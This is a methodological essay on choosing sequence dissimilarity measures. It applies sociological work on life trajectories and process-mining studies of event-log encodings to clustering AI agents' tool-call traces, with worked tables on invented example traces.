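In sociology, Studer and Ritschard (2014) compared distances on artificial sequences, without relying on an outcome. *A comparative review of sequence dissimilarity measures* reports how the distances respond to five aspects of a career or family history: which states occur, the total time in each, when each occurs, how long each uninterrupted spell lasts, and the order of the spells. Studer and Ritschard concluded that some distances perform poorly but none is best for every purpose, so the choice should depend on the aspect of interest. Their shorter version, *What matters in differences between life trajectories* (2016), derives guidelines for choosing a distance.

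The five aspects apply to tool calls too, if a spell is a streak of calls to the same tool:

| Pair | Tools used | Total per tool | Timing | Length of streaks | Order of streaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces 1 and 2 (swap) | Same | Same | Differs | Same | Differs |
| Traces 1 and 3 (loop) | Same | Differs | Differs | Same | Differs |
| Trace 1 and S R E E E E E T X (edit streak) | Same | Differs | Differs | Differs | Same |
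| Traces 7 and 8 (blocks exchanged) | Same | Same | Differs | Same | Differs |

A distance that depends only on totals misses the swap and the exchanged blocks. One that depends only on the order of streaks misses the edit streak, and so does dynamic time warping. Timing transfers worst to agents, even though it differs in every row. In a career, position usually stands for age, and losing a job at 25 isn't the same as losing it at 55. The twentieth step of an agent's run has no such fixed meaning, and one extra read at the start shifts every later step.

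Careers in one study usually cover the same span of years, while agent runs vary greatly in length, so the simulations are of limited use as a guide for analyzing agent logs. The list of aspects is more useful than any ranking of distance measures, because using it requires the analyst to decide which aspects should count before looking at clusters.

Studer and Ritschard also criticise the rule that gives a substitution a lower penalty when one state often follows the other. They propose comparing states by what tends to follow each one. In the eight example traces, this changes which tools look alike. The penalty below is a chi-square distance, which squares the differences between two tools' next-step shares, divides each by how common that next step is overall, adds up the results, and takes the square root.

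| Substitution | Cost from transition rates | Cost from the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and test | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Read and edit | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Read and test | 1.50 | 0.36 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. The closest pair changes from an edit and a test to a read and a test. This is somewhat better for an analyst who cares about verification, but it also means that replacing a test with a read adds little distance. The eight traces are invented, so we can't tell from them what would happen in real logs.

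### Event logs from business processes

The largest comparison of encodings comes from process mining, where Barbon Junior and colleagues ranked combinations of encoding, algorithm and settings on each of 1,091 event logs. The encodings included bigrams, trigrams, vectors that record only which activities occurred, and position profiles, which describe each step by how common its activity is at that position in the log.

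Encoding order also worked poorly in this comparison. Vectors recording which activities occurred, grouped into ten clusters by agglomerative clustering, gave the best result on 469 logs, more than any other combination. Position profiles with the same algorithm and number of clusters were best on 171 logs, and trigrams were best on only four.

The way the paper scores clusters explains some of this. One of its three criteria counts the distinct traces in each cluster, subtracts 1 per cluster and divides the sum by the number of traces in the log. Lower is better. If V is the number of distinct traces, N the number of all traces and k the number of clusters, and identical traces stay together, the score is

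(V − k) / N

Each additional cluster lowers this criterion, whatever the cluster contains, so ten, the largest number of clusters the researchers allowed for this algorithm, unsurprisingly won often. The second criterion, the silhouette score, favours coarse encodings. Because of the third, running time, k-means did not win on any log.

Barbon Junior and colleagues then trained a model to recommend an encoding from 93 properties of a log. It reached an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for always recommending the vectors that record which activities occurred. The corresponding scores for recommending the clustering algorithm and its settings were 0.61 and 0.48. A log's properties therefore help predict which encoding will rank well, but only modestly. The number of events in the log accounted for more than half of the properties' total importance, perhaps because running time is part of the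 ranking.

In contrast, Bose and van der Aalst found that trigrams consistently beat activity counts on their log of telephone repairs. The two tests used different logs, and one counted trigrams while the other recorded only their presence. But much of the disagreement probably comes from how the clusters were judged. Bose and van der Aalst judged clusters by their process models, while Barbon Junior's ranking favors compact clusters, which traces with few trigrams in common rarely form.
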